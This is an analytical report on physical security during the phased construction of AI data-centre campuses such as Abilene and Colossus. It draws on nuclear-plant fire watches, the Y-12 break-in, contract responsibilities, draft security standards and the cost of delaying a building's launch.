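AI operators don't publish how long their temporary measures last, but government auditors have looked at the same problem at US nuclear reactors. In 1975 a worker's candle started a seven-hour cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, made plants use distance, fire barriers or fireproof wrapping to protect the cables they need for a safe shutdown. A plant with a faulty barrier can use an "interim compensatory measure" until it makes the repair. This is usually a fire watch, in which staff stand in one place or walk rounds looking for signs of fire.

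GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) reports that staff at one reactor unit kept up fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals around openings in fire barriers. GAO visited a nonrepresentative sample of 10 of the country's 65 nuclear sites, so the case shows that the system allowed such long watches but can't establish how common they were. NRC guidance called for quick repairs but set no limit on how long a watch could continue. The agency also kept no central record of long-running measures, so its inspectors had no way to spot trends.

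Some of the delay came from problems with the fire wrap used to protect cables. Thermo-Lag, a widely used wrap, failed tests in the late 1980s, and the NRC's inspector general later found that plants and the agency had accepted falsified results for it. A second wrap, Hemyc, came under suspicion in 1993, and the NRC took more than ten years to finish large-scale tests and order corrections. Plants that distrusted the wrap on their cables kept sending people on patrol to check for fire.

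Exceptions to the fire rules for nuclear plants also lasted. By 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had granted over 900 exemptions, and one site used 15 of them to rely on 584 manual actions, such as a worker turning a valve by hand. Some plant operators told the auditors that NRC officials had approved other manual actions orally but not in writing. Years later, neither side could easily show what the agency had agreed to.

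GAO asked the NRC to limit how long a plant could use an interim measure, identify measures past that limit and set deadlines for ending them. The NRC declined to set the limit, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). It did begin collecting figures on measures more than 18 months old, and the number of plant areas relying on them rose between June and December 2011. Officials first expected the number to fall after a November 2012 deadline for a related set of repairs. By August 2012 they were no longer sure, because checking those repairs might uncover more work and lead to more fire watches.

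### The break-in at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and defaced the building where it stores highly enriched uranium. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. A fixed camera covering the place where they got in had been out of service for about six months, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

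When a camera or sensor broke, Y-12 usually sent a guard to look. Guards said they often learned a camera was broken only when they tried to use it. On the night of the break-in, one guard silenced an alarm without looking outside, and another didn't see the trespassers on his camera screen. Guards heard hammering on the wall and took it for maintenance. They said crews often turned up at night without warning, but site officials replied that such work went through an approval process.

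The repairs had stalled partly because the guards were there. Federal officials told the inspector general that they could not press the contractor for repairs as long as it had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One said that cost could leave equipment unrepaired and "cause compensatory measures to become permanent". Maintenance workers were also installing an $85 million security upgrade with no extra staff, which delayed repairs to existing equipment. The same could easily happen on a phased campus if the technicians who should fix Building 1's alarms are busy fitting out Building 2.

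Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of broken security equipment, but nobody worked out whether the faults, taken together, left one area exposed. The inspector general blamed several failures, including poor communication and divided management, so the report can't establish how much the reliance on guards contributed. It is still evidence that a broken camera can be a risk even when a guard covers for it. A senior security official said that relying too much on guards to cover for broken equipment, along with frequent false alarms, may have made the guards complacent.

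### When a guard is as good as an alarm

In an April 2009 letter to a member of Congress, the NRC argued that adequate compensatory measures give comparable protection "regardless of how long" plants use them, because a reactor has several layers of fire defence and inspectors check a sample of the measures. The fire record partly supports this argument. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and the NRC classed every one as having limited safety significance, but none tested whether a fire watch could save a reactor's shutdown cables.

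NRC officials told GAO that the agency prefers barriers to human action because barriers are more reliable. A person on fire watch who stays at a faulty seal all day will probably notice smoke quickly, while one who comes past every hour may arrive when a fire is nearly an hour old. NRC inspectors had criticised some plants for relying too much on hourly watches.

The same difference applies at a data hall. Unlike a door sensor, a guard who stays at a loading dock can question a stranger or notice that a delivery looks wrong. An hourly patrol falls far short of the five-minute response that US rules for secure rooms call for where material is left out. A guard at a fixed post may therefore work as well as the alarm, or better, for as long as the guard stays alert. A shared badge is worse than a personal one from the first day because it doesn't identify the person using it.

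The US security rule for reactors, as eCFR shows it after a March 2026 amendment, requires a compensatory measure to protect as well as the equipment it replaces. The rule's paragraph on these measures sets times for starting them but not for ending them. The claim that a guard protects as well as a machine would be easier to trust if operators tested guards as often as machines. The same rule requires plants to test intrusion alarms at least every seven days. An AI operator could send someone to try to get in through the guarded dock each week and time the guard's response.

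Guards are expensive even when they work. In *Methodology for Risk Informed Assessment of Physical Security Compensatory Measures*, Yadav (2026) calls the habit of posting them immediately inefficient. His slides, from Idaho National Laboratory, give a total of more than 2,000 hours a year at one facility but don't define whose hours they are. If they are guard hours, that is about one person's working year. Yadav proposes ranking each fault by how much it lowers the chance of stopping an attack, then using the ranking to require cover immediately, within 36 hours or within 72 hours. He tried the method on a hypothetical plant. His deadlines are for starting cover, but an operator could use the same ranking to decide which repairs to finish first.

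### Tents and gas turbines

Both AI cases show that calling something temporary is a poor guide to how long it will stay, though neither is a security failure in itself.

In 2025 Meta began putting AI chips in tent-like halls in Ohio, because it could put up light structures faster than conventional buildings. The chips inside are as valuable as those in a permanent hall. Moving them means switching them off, and a month of idleness would cost $65 million on the assumptions used earlier for an Abilene building. A company that plans to replace such a hall in two years will therefore have a strong reason to leave it in place. Light walls also delay an intruder less than concrete does, so security depends more on the fence and guards outside. This design can be sound if the operator plans the guarding for as long as the chips will actually be there and keeps its most sensitive models elsewhere.

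The gas turbines for SpaceXAI's Colossus data centres are better documented because their temporary status became a legal question. At Colossus 1, the company relied on a local rule that let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit, according to TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*. It ran as many as 35 turbines there, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports. The turbines that stayed therefore became permanent after a regulator had reviewed them.

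Mississippi officials required no permit for the Colossus 2 turbines in Southaven, largely because the companies called them temporary, according to Insurance Journal's *Why the Trump Administration Is Defending Musk’s xAI Data Centers in Court* (2026). In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency finalised a rule confirming that pollution controls also cover temporary turbines. Wittenberg's *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (2026) reports that Mississippi issued an air permit for power generation at the site in March. A month later the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over 27 turbines that it said still had no permit, seeking penalties of up to $124,400 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026).

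On 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected the company's argument that the turbines were exempt as "mobile" equipment. The state had accepted that description in July 2025 because each turbine would stay on a flatbed trailer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Putting a turbine or a camera on a trailer makes it movable but doesn't show that anyone plans to move it. The ruling lets the case continue, and the court has not yet decided whether to order the turbines to stop.

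Turbines at Southaven had up to 12 months as temporary equipment, and some then received five more because the permanent ones were late, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). In August the company said that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant. That could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). On that schedule, turbines that began arriving in August 2025 could still be there two years later, though the new grid connection at Colossus 2 may let the company retire some of them sooner.

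### Rules for ending temporary measures

The simplest remedy is to give every temporary measure an owner and an expiry date. The owner should be a post on the operator's staff, such as the duty security manager, because a named contractor will leave. The date needs more thought, since a guard who goes home on the expiry date leaves the door with neither guard nor alarm. Exceptions can safely end by themselves, but substitutes should stay until the permanent control works, with a missed date setting off something else. A register for an invented campus might look like this:

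| Measure | Owner | Review after | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge shared by a pipefitting crew | Badge office | 7 days | The badge stops working |
| Permission to carry phones in Hall A | Hall manager | 14 days | The ban returns |
| Guard at Building 1's loading dock | Duty security manager | 30 days | The guard stays, and the campus director gets the repair bill |
| Trailer camera on the south fence | Control-room manager | Next handover | The camera stays, and a technician checks what it can see |

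End dates for temporary measures are easy to extend, as at Southaven, and each extension tends to look reasonable when the replacement is only a few months away. It helps to write down at the start what must happen before the measure ends, such as a successful test of the dock alarm, and to record every extension beside the original date. Sometimes the temporary measure should become permanent. If a guard at the dock works better than the alarm would, the operator can keep the post, with proper funding and regular tests.

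A limit on how many temporary measures can be open at once makes the security team close old ones before adding new ones. Suppose each building at Abilene had opened with ten, on the dates Epoch AI gives. If the team closed every measure after 90 days, an average of about 12 would have been open during the overlap period. If it closed none, the average would have been 28, with 80 open once the last two buildings went live. Even with closure after 90 days, 40 would have been open that day, because four buildings had started up within the previous eight weeks. A limit of 30 would therefore have stopped the last handover, or more likely someone would have raised the limit.

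People can also get round a limit by recording three faults as one or by not recording them at all. A single total can hide the kind of problem found at Y-12, where nobody had considered the faults in one area together. Three open measures on one side of Building 2 may matter more than a dozen spread across the campus. A limit for each stretch of the boundary would expose such a cluster, provided that someone walks the site and checks the register against what is there.

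Under automatic escalation, a measure that stays open too long goes to a more senior manager who can pay for the repair. However, senior managers can get used to signing. Y-12's managers received their list of faults every day and it changed little. The reactor security rule partly addresses this by requiring people independent of those who run the security programme to review it at least every 24 months. The results go to the plant manager and to a corporate manager at least one level higher. Two years is too long for a campus that may be finished in 13 months, but the independent reviewer is worth copying. Pantex, a sister site of Y-12 in Texas, required federal approval for each compensatory measure.

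NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), guidance for its inspectors, covers temporary alterations that a nuclear plant makes to support maintenance. These need only a maintenance risk assessment unless the plant expects them to stay for more than 90 days while the reactor is running, in which case it must also carry out the review required for permanent changes. If the review finds, for example, that an alteration would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the plant needs the NRC's approval before making it. The guidance also treats a half-finished permanent change as a temporary alteration. A close equivalent on a campus would be a door alarm that is mounted but not yet wired to the control room.

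Whether a review is required depends on how long the plant expects the alteration to last, so an optimistic estimate of 80 days avoids it. The plant also does the first assessment itself. An AI operator could avoid relying on estimates by counting the actual days since a measure started.

A 90-day review can also come too late on a campus that opens buildings quickly. By Epoch AI's dates, Abilene's second building opened 89 days after its first, so a review of Building 1's temporary measures on day 90 would have come a day too late to stop the builders from copying them. On a campus like that, the operator would do better to review the temporary measures still in place before each handover, while it can still change the next building's drawings, and to use the 90-day review for any that remain after the last handover.

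## Who is responsible and which standards apply

Every temporary security measure needs a company responsible for it, and at Abilene it isn't obvious which company that should be. At least five companies are involved in the eight Stargate buildings, and the contracts that divide security among them do not appear to be public.

### The companies at Abilene

Lancium, an energy and land company, owns the ground. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a trade database, Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computing capacity for OpenAI. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which probably have no daily role on the site. Epoch AI treats Oracle as the owner of the chips rather than the operator of the facility, so Crusoe most likely runs the buildings.

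The roles in this table come from those sources. The last column is an inference from how such leases usually work.

| Company | Role | What it probably controls on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Landowner | The outer edge of the site and its grid connection |
| Crusoe | Developer and landlord | The building schedule, and power and cooling in finished buildings |
| DPR and other contractors | Builders | Gates, fences and working methods in the construction zone |
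| Oracle | Chip owner and cloud operator | Racks, networks and entry to the data halls |
| OpenAI | User | Its models, its data and the accounts that reach them |

The guess about Lancium is based partly on its role at another Texas campus, Childress. Lancium owns the land there and will manage the energy infrastructure while Crusoe develops the site, according to TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas*.

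OpenAI would lose the most if its model weights were stolen, but it has the least control over the surrounding site. It has an agreement with Oracle, Oracle leases from Crusoe, and Crusoe hires the main contractors, who hire the subcontractors. A request from OpenAI about a subcontractor's fence would have to pass through four agreements.

### Where responsibility falls between them

A building contract usually puts the main contractor in charge of the site, including who enters and how crews work, until the owner accepts the building. The owner can inspect the work and withhold payment but doesn't normally direct the crews. On a phased project the owner takes the site back one building at a time, so the contract has to state who controls the ground between buildings. A clause that hands over "Building 2" may leave out the road beside it or the cable duct underneath.

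Dunton describes a split in which the builders are responsible for fences and the security team for cameras. At Abilene, the two groups probably work for different companies. Suppose a subcontractor removes a fence panel between unfinished Building 6 and live Building 4 to bring in a machine. The panel belongs to the contractor, and the camera that should cover the gap belongs to Crusoe or Oracle. A guard who sees the gap can call a supervisor but can't order the crew to close it. The simplest remedy is to name one person on each shift who can stop any work at the boundary, but every contract, including the subcontractor's, has to give that person this authority.

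Who pays for the work can also divide responsibility. A Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation filing for the $384 million fit-out of Building 8 shows that the tenant is not funding the work. Contractors tend to take instructions from whoever pays them, so if Oracle wanted a stronger door or a different cable route, it would probably have to ask Crusoe and agree with it on who would pay.

A building can also start running chips before its construction formally ends. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists 21 December 2026 as the construction completion date for Building 7, which Epoch AI estimates went live on 1 November. If both dates are right, chips ran for 50 days in a building that the contractor had not formally finished, and Oracle and the contractor could each have assumed that the other was checking the doors. However, the filing dates from April 2025, and the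 builders may have finished earlier than planned.

Contracts handle damage better than they handle spying. A severed cable leads to a repair bill, which gives everyone a reason to find out who cut it. A copied encryption key costs the contractor nothing and may never be discovered, so the contractor has no financial reason to look for the culprit.

### Microsoft's buildings next door

Crusoe (2026) announced on 27 March that it would put up two more buildings for Microsoft beside the Stargate campus, with their own 900 MW power plant. Each building has a planned IT power of 336 MW, more than three times that of a Stargate building. OpenAI had considered expanding onto the site but decided to put the capacity elsewhere, according to an Associated Press story on WTOP.

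Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* dates the start of land clearing to 2 November 2025, and its latest satellite image, from mid-January 2026, shows clearing still in progress. In March, Crusoe described site preparation as under way. In late August, Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* still listed the January observation as the latest. The next stage may be a "campus core" building of about 126,000 square feet, listed in a Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation filing at the neighbouring address, with work planned from April 2026 to June 2027. The filing's description of the work doesn't mention Microsoft, so the link is probable but not certain.

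Crusoe expects to bring power to the first Microsoft building in mid-2027. Epoch AI projects that the two buildings will open on 17 September and 11 November 2027, based on completion dates in state filings.

On those dates, construction beside the Stargate buildings will continue for 375 days after the last of them opened. With all eight live throughout, that makes 3,000 live-building days, compared with 1,141 during the Stargate campus's own overlap. The two totals aren't fully comparable, because Microsoft's builders work on a separate project. If a good fence and some distance separate the sites, each day of their work carries less risk than a day when crews are bolting equipment to the building next door.

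Crusoe is the only company known to have a role in both projects. Nothing public suggests that Oracle or OpenAI has any say over the crews working for Microsoft, even though those crews may dig near the two companies' cables. W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports that in December 2025 Crusoe thanked the 7,000 tradespeople who came to Abilene every day. Some of the crews working for Microsoft may also know the Stargate buildings well, because Crusoe has good reason to keep good workers for the project next door.

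The electrical arrangements look easier. Each project has its own gas plant, and Oracle has described the 350 MW plant on its side as a backup to the grid, so a fault during testing of Microsoft's plant is less likely to reach a live Stargate hall. It is unclear whether the two sites share roads, water mains or fibre routes. The two guard forces will need at least each other's phone numbers and an agreement on who responds if someone cuts the fence between them.

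### Colossus, where one company holds most of the roles

Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI also owns and runs the chips there, trains its Grok models on them, and directs much of the construction. If a trench came too close to an operating data hall, one manager could in principle stop the digging without consulting a landlord or a tenant.

The users are more varied than they were. Heffernan, whose investor commentary relays press reports of the deals, says Anthropic rents Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. He says Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 processors from October 2026, and Reflection AI, another AI developer, took capacity at Colossus 2 in July for $150 million a month. The three deals total about $2.3 billion a month. Heffernan also describes another building beside Colossus 2 that Musk announced in July, so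 at least one outside customer has construction next to the halls it rents.

Concentrating the roles in one company closes the gaps between companies but removes a check. At Abilene, Oracle receives buildings that another company put up and has its own reasons to inspect them. At Colossus, SpaceX inspects its own work. Its customers could push for better security, but after the September outage the company apologised to them without publicly disclosing the cause. They also depend on a landlord that competes with them. There is no public information on whether their contracts let them inspect the halls or the adjacent construction.

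### What the NIST draft leaves out

NIST published its draft on AI data-centre security, by Guo and Tomlinson, on 27 July 2026. The draft covers the computing environment (chips, storage, networks and management systems). It leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and personnel to a related initiative, although these include most of what adjacent construction affects.

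Readers who skip the introduction could misunderstand the draft's scope, because Guo and Tomlinson say there that they use "AI data center" and "AI data center computing environment" interchangeably. A company could therefore follow the whole draft without putting up a fence. Guo and Tomlinson also note that hardware at these sites fails daily, sometimes hourly, which means that repair technicians keep entering, but the draft doesn't cover how to vet them.

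Guo and Tomlinson's draft was open for comment until 25 September. NIST's page for it showed no later version on 24 August, and a final text soon after comments closed would be unusually quick. Guo and Tomlinson give no publication date when they introduce the companion work on buildings and people.

NIST's advice is voluntary for private companies, though it may eventually become mandatory for some. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the US government made an earlier NIST catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, binding on contractors, and expects that the new guidance could enter procurement rules in the same way. The firm, which offers to help clients comment on the draft, reads it as dividing responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners, with operators responsible for more than the others. At Abilene, "operator"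 could mean Crusoe, which probably runs the buildings, or Oracle, which runs the cloud service inside them.

### What the SL5 draft assumes

Thiergart and colleagues come closer to covering construction because they start with the requirements that take longest to meet. They want designers to consider layers of security when choosing a site and laying out its buildings, and companies to pass supply-chain requirements down to subcontractors. But their physical rules, such as continuous walls and double-door entrances, mostly describe a finished facility. The choice of ICD 705 rules is still open, so an operator can't yet tell whether the draft will require a construction security plan.

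No company has to follow the draft. The March 2026 version is numbered 0.1 and labelled preliminary. Most of its rules refer to "the organization", as if one company ran everything. Where the landlord, the chip owner and the user are three separate companies, they would have to agree whose security officer approves the building. Thiergart and colleagues' provisional acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and several Anthropic staff, but nobody from Oracle, Crusoe, Lancium, Microsoft or SpaceX, the companies that control the buildings and fences at Abilene and Memphis.

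### Commercial certificates and UK guidance

Data-centre companies often point customers to a SOC 2 report, which gives an independent auditor's opinion on a company's controls, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which confirms that the company manages information security systematically. Both can include physical security, but the company defines the scope and can limit it to the live buildings. The auditor then has no duty to look at the construction zone.

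SOC 2 reports also pose a timing problem, because they often cover a period of up to a year. By Epoch AI's dates, a 12-month period that started when Abilene's Building 1 opened would have included three more openings and ended with six live buildings. Door tests done in the second month would not have covered all six.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares these two and other common standards with the needs of an AI training site. It concludes that none of the most widely used standards was written for that purpose, although many of their controls remain useful. It also finds that data-centre standards for physical security rarely do enough about the signals that equipment gives off, except in classified settings. It suggests starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and adding what AI clusters need. The analysis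 covers only sites with one owner and one tenant, which excludes Abilene, and it warns that other ownership models complicate the problem.

*AI Security Priorities* draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, who still count measurable technical standards among the things to build. It ranks protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Several of its authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells such assessments.

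In Britain, the National Protective Security Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre publish advice for data-centre operators and their customers. It is broader than the NIST draft, covering perimeters, buildings, data halls, staff and suppliers, but it deals mainly with sites in operation and has no legal force in Texas or Tennessee. The international standard ISO 19650-5 does apply during design and construction, but it covers access to sensitive information, such as drawings, and not which electricians may enter Building 2.

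### Laws

No AI law in force appears to set security rules for the construction phase. The nearest provisions, in the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier developers, cover how developers of the most capable models protect them, and place no duties on building contractors. Other laws do apply to building sites. Wiley Rein's alert mentions local moratoriums on new data centres and federal bans on some foreign equipment, and the usual rules on trespass and worker safety also apply. Texas also checks new buildings for disabled access, which is why the state filings that list Abilene's guard house exist.

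## Schedule pressure and the power to delay a launch

No AI law appears to require security checks before a building opens, so companies decide whether to wait for them, and they lose money every day the building sits idle.

### What a day of delay costs

Epoch AI estimates that an Abilene building and its chips cost $3.9 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, each idle day costs the owner about $2.1 million, and a one-week hold on a finished building costs about $15 million. This assumes that everything else is ready, that the chips do no work during the hold, and that the owner will retire them on a fixed date because newer chips have overtaken them. If the owner could run them for an extra week at the end instead, the loss would be smaller.

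| Assumption | Cost per day | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, even write-off | $2.1 million | $15.0 million |
| Three years | $3.6 million | $24.9 million |
| Seven years | $1.5 million | $10.7 million |
| 30 percent of the value lost in the first year | $3.2 million | $22.4 million |
| Five years, plus 8 percent a year for the money tied up | $3.0 million | $20.9 million |
| Five years, two buildings held together | $4.3 million | $29.9 million |
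| Five years, one hall of four held | $0.5 million | $3.7 million |

When a launch is delayed, the share of the campus that has to wait matters as much as the lifetime of the chips. According to Epoch AI's dates, Abilene's last six buildings opened in pairs, so a fault in anything a pair shared, such as a fence, could have delayed both buildings. A fault in one of four halls need not delay the other three if a secure wall separates them.

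Lost rent could exceed the lost value. There seems to be no published rent for a single Abilene building, but Heffernan's account of SpaceX's deal with Google gives a price of $920 million a month for about 110,000 processors. Epoch AI puts about 50,000 processors in Abilene's Building 1, which would bring in roughly $14 million a day at that price. The price is second-hand and comes from another company's contract, and the rent shouldn't be added to the $2.1 million because it has to pay for the chips. Still, the estimate suggests that the write-off understates what the companies think they lose.

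A week's hold that costs $15 million pays for itself if the extra checks lower the chance of a model theft by one percentage point and a theft would cost more than $1.5 billion. If they lower it by only a tenth of a point, a theft would have to cost more than $15 billion. The cost of delay is easy to calculate, but nobody can estimate the probability of a theft or the resulting loss with much confidence, which puts the security team at a disadvantage in a meeting about the opening date.

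### How the pressure reaches the security team

Building contracts commonly set a completion date and liquidated damages, a sum the contractor owes for each day it is late. *Data Center Risks Include Schedules, Supply Chain, Labor* (Adra, Geyer and Dahl) lists these damages and compressed schedules among the risks that data-centre developers have to manage.

Suppose a contract charges the contractor $500,000 for each day it finishes late. If passing the security tests is part of completion, a retest that runs a week past the deadline costs the contractor $3.5 million, and its managers will press the tester to accept a door that nearly works. If the contract leaves security out, the contractor is paid on time and the operator bears the whole cost of delaying the launch. The operator may also owe the contractor for lost time if the operator's security team caused the delay. Withholding a fixed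 sum for each unrepaired security fault would give the contractor a reason to fix the door but not to rush the test.

Security checks also tend to come near the end, so every earlier delay cuts into the time for them. If ten earlier stages each slip by two days and the opening date doesn't move, a two-week window for checks disappears and the project is still six days behind. Faults are hardest to fix at that point. According to Dunton, suppliers should expect six to 12 months or more of reviews, pilots and integration tests before an operator adopts a product as standard. A security team that finds in the last week that a badge reader won't work with its control system can't just switch to another make. Dunton recommends involving security staff before designers settle the ground works, structure, power and plumbing.

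Budgets also put pressure on security, but more slowly. Dunton says managers often cut security first when a project needs to save money, and that the missing equipment is retrofitted later. She adds that data-centre owners cut it less often than owners in other industries, because a cut can cause trouble with auditors. An older rule of thumb gave physical security 1 to 1.5 percent of the build cost, and she argues that many projects now need more.

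Her breakdown of a typical budget has no line for computers, so her percentages apply to the building alone. The construction and fit-out plans for Abilene's Building 1 came to $432 million. Five percent of that is about $22 million, or ten days of delay at $2.1 million a day, and 1 percent is about $4 million, or two days. The true budget may be higher if the plans left out some of the power and cooling equipment. Even so, an operator with a 1 percent budget could double it for about the cost of a two-day delay. Extra spending early on, for more testers or for cameras that work the first time, is therefore cheap if it saves even a few days at the end.

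### Injuries at Abilene as a sign of haste

There is no public record of anyone skipping security checks at Abilene to save time. Injury records are the nearest substitute, because US employers must report severe injuries to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

Chow found three OSHA cases from 2025 in which Abilene workers broke legs:

- On 23 May a mini excavator reversed over a worker who was helping its operator check the depth of a trench. The OSHA report, which RecallCheck's *DPR Construction Inc* reproduces, says the machine's track caught his measuring stick and pulled him down.
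- About a week later, three glass panels weighing 1,400 pounds together fell on a worker's leg. His employer, Abilene Glass & Mirror, told OSHA that its staff "were in a rush to complete the project" and had since had training.
- On 28 July a pipe jack slipped and knocked a worker off a ladder. OSHA found that the equipment was unsafe and fined the subcontractor $21,000, then cut the fine to $13,000, citing the firm's good faith and lack of repeat violations.

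The glass firm's statement is the best evidence of haste, since the company had little to gain by admitting it to a regulator, but it covers only one crew on one job. In March 2026, a falling chain concussed Daniel Gonzalez, a lorry driver, at a second Stargate site. He told Chow that another worker had described staff as short-handed and rushed that day. Gonzalez is suing two contractors there and says safety has improved since.

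Public records can also make an accident look less serious than it was. OSHA fined DPR $5,674 over the excavator. DPR contested the citation and blamed the worker, and OSHA withdrew the citation and the fine in a settlement. A former OSHA adviser called the withdrawal highly unusual because DPR had agreed to correct a hazard. *DPR Construction Inc*, the company's page in FastDOL's database of federal enforcement records, lists one inspection, one violation and $0 in penalties at Abilene.

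The companies dispute the article's broader picture. Oracle says that its review with its partners did not support the central claims, that the site has had no work-related deaths, and that its partners have done more than 14,000 safety inspections. It puts the injury rate at about 2.5 times below the benchmark for non-residential construction, but declined to give Chow the data behind that figure. Crusoe claims a similar margin for its Texas campuses over nearly 23 million working hours (Stiles, 2026, *Safety is not a metric. It's a culture*). DPR told Chow that there was no credible evidence of systemic safety problems.

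A low rate on a site this large still means many injuries. The rate counts recordable injuries per 200,000 working hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. If the benchmark were 2, Abilene's rate would be 0.8, or about 80 recordable injuries over 20 million hours.

Employers write these records themselves, and Chow cites a 2004 study which estimated that official logs missed between 33 and 69 percent of work-related injuries and illnesses. But the industry benchmark depends on the same kind of logs. If the industry as a whole missed 33 percent, Abilene's logs would have to miss about 73 percent for its true rate to match the industry's. That is possible, especially where workers have signed non-disclosure agreements, but the study alone doesn't disprove the companies' claim. In Human Resources Director's *Why insurers are watching the workforce behind AI data center construction* (2026),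 an executive at the insurer Zurich sees higher exposure to injury on these projects but says contractors are prioritizing safety.

These injuries are weak evidence about security. The three fractures all happened before Building 1 went live, so they aren't evidence of how crews behaved beside running chips. People who rush a glass delivery may also rush a cable inspection, and a subcontractor too short of staff to watch a reversing excavator probably can't spare anyone to watch a gap in a fence. However, different people usually test doors and cancel badges, and they could do that work well or badly whatever the site's safety record. Injuries are also easier to notice than skipped inspections, because an uninspected wall looks the same as an inspected one.

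### Who can refuse to open a building

An operator can leave the launch decision to the project team, give its security chief the power to refuse, or require approval from an outside body.

| Who decides | Cost in time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Project team accepts the risk | Almost none | Refusing means missing its own deadline |
| Security chief can refuse | About $2.1 million a day for each building held | A chief executive can overrule or replace the chief |
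| Outside body approves first | Months of notice, though most can overlap with construction | It needs legal power and enough inspectors |

When a project team accepts a risk, someone signs a note recording that a control doesn't work and that the building will open anyway. This is often sensible, since a broken camera in an inner corridor may not justify a day's delay that costs $2.1 million. It goes wrong when the person who signs won't bear the loss. If a manager at Crusoe accepted a faulty door at Abilene, any model stolen as a result would belong to OpenAI. The company that owns the model should therefore sign for any risk to it.

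A security chief's refusal works best when it needs nobody else's cooperation. OpenAI's security chief has no authority over Crusoe's fences, but OpenAI could decline to load its model weights into a hall, whatever its landlord's schedule. OpenAI might still have to pay Oracle for the idle capacity, depending on their contract. A security chief who doesn't bear the cost of a delay may also refuse too readily. Agreeing on the list of tests before construction starts reduces that risk and makes it harder for the chief executive to call a refusal unreasonable.

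US reactor licensing is the clearest case of outside approval. Under eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* (10 CFR 52.103), a company may not operate a new reactor until the NRC finds that it meets the acceptance criteria in its licence. These criteria are part of a list of inspections, tests and analyses that the company and the NRC settle in advance. The company must give the NRC at least 270 days' notice of its planned fuel-loading date and update the schedule every 30 days. At least 180 days before that date, the NRC publishes a notice, and anyone affected has 60 days to request a hearing. The request must make an initial case that the reactor does not meet a criterion and that this would endanger the public. The NRC can allow interim operation during a hearing if it has reasonable assurance of safety.

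Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first reactor to go through this process. It had to satisfy 398 items, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022). The company finished its paperwork on 29 July 2022, and the NRC approved the unit five days later, on 3 August. The NRC could act that quickly because its staff relied mainly on the company's notifications and on inspections they had already done of the underlying work (Federal Register, 2022). At $2.1 million a day, a five-day wait for an Abilene building would cost about $11 million.

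The NRC also approved Unit 3 while Unit 4 was still under construction beside it and 96 percent complete, according to PR Newswire's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirms Unit 3 meets strict nuclear safety*. Unit 4 needed its own approval, which the NRC (2023) announced in July 2023, when three units were operating next to it. For reactors made of several modules, the rule allows a separate finding for each module as construction proceeds, which is close to what a phased campus would need.

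Industrial Info Resources reports that the Vogtle expansion ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. It doesn't attribute the overruns to the approval step, and five days would account for only a small part of the delay. But the companies spent a long time documenting the 398 items, and there is no public estimate of what that cost.

The reactor model's 270-day notice period would have been hard to meet at Abilene. Counted back from 26 September 2025, it would have required the operator to name Building 1's opening date by 30 December 2024, three weeks before the Stargate project was public. Notice for Building 2 would have been due in late March 2025. Campus builders rarely know their dates that far ahead, so a shorter notice period with frequent updates would suit them better. The model's fixed list of criteria is worth copying, along with inspections during construction so that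 little remains to check in the last week.

An outside approver can come under schedule pressure too. The NRC is losing staff faster than usual, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Senators have asked whether the push for speed could lead to "skipped steps". In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page licensing overhaul. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. The newer rules for commercial reactors also ban operating before approval (eCFR). The hearing deadlines that the NRC adopted in November 2026 don't apply to a new reactor's initial operation, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

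Intelligence facilities also need approval before use, from the accrediting official described earlier. There seems to be no published average for how long accreditation takes. The official usually works for the same government that wants the room, so both have an interest in opening it, but a contractor can't overrule the official to meet a date. The new US embassy in Moscow is the extreme case of late discovery. Officials let construction continue after a warning, which led to nearly 15 years of delay and more than $370 million in costs.

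### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

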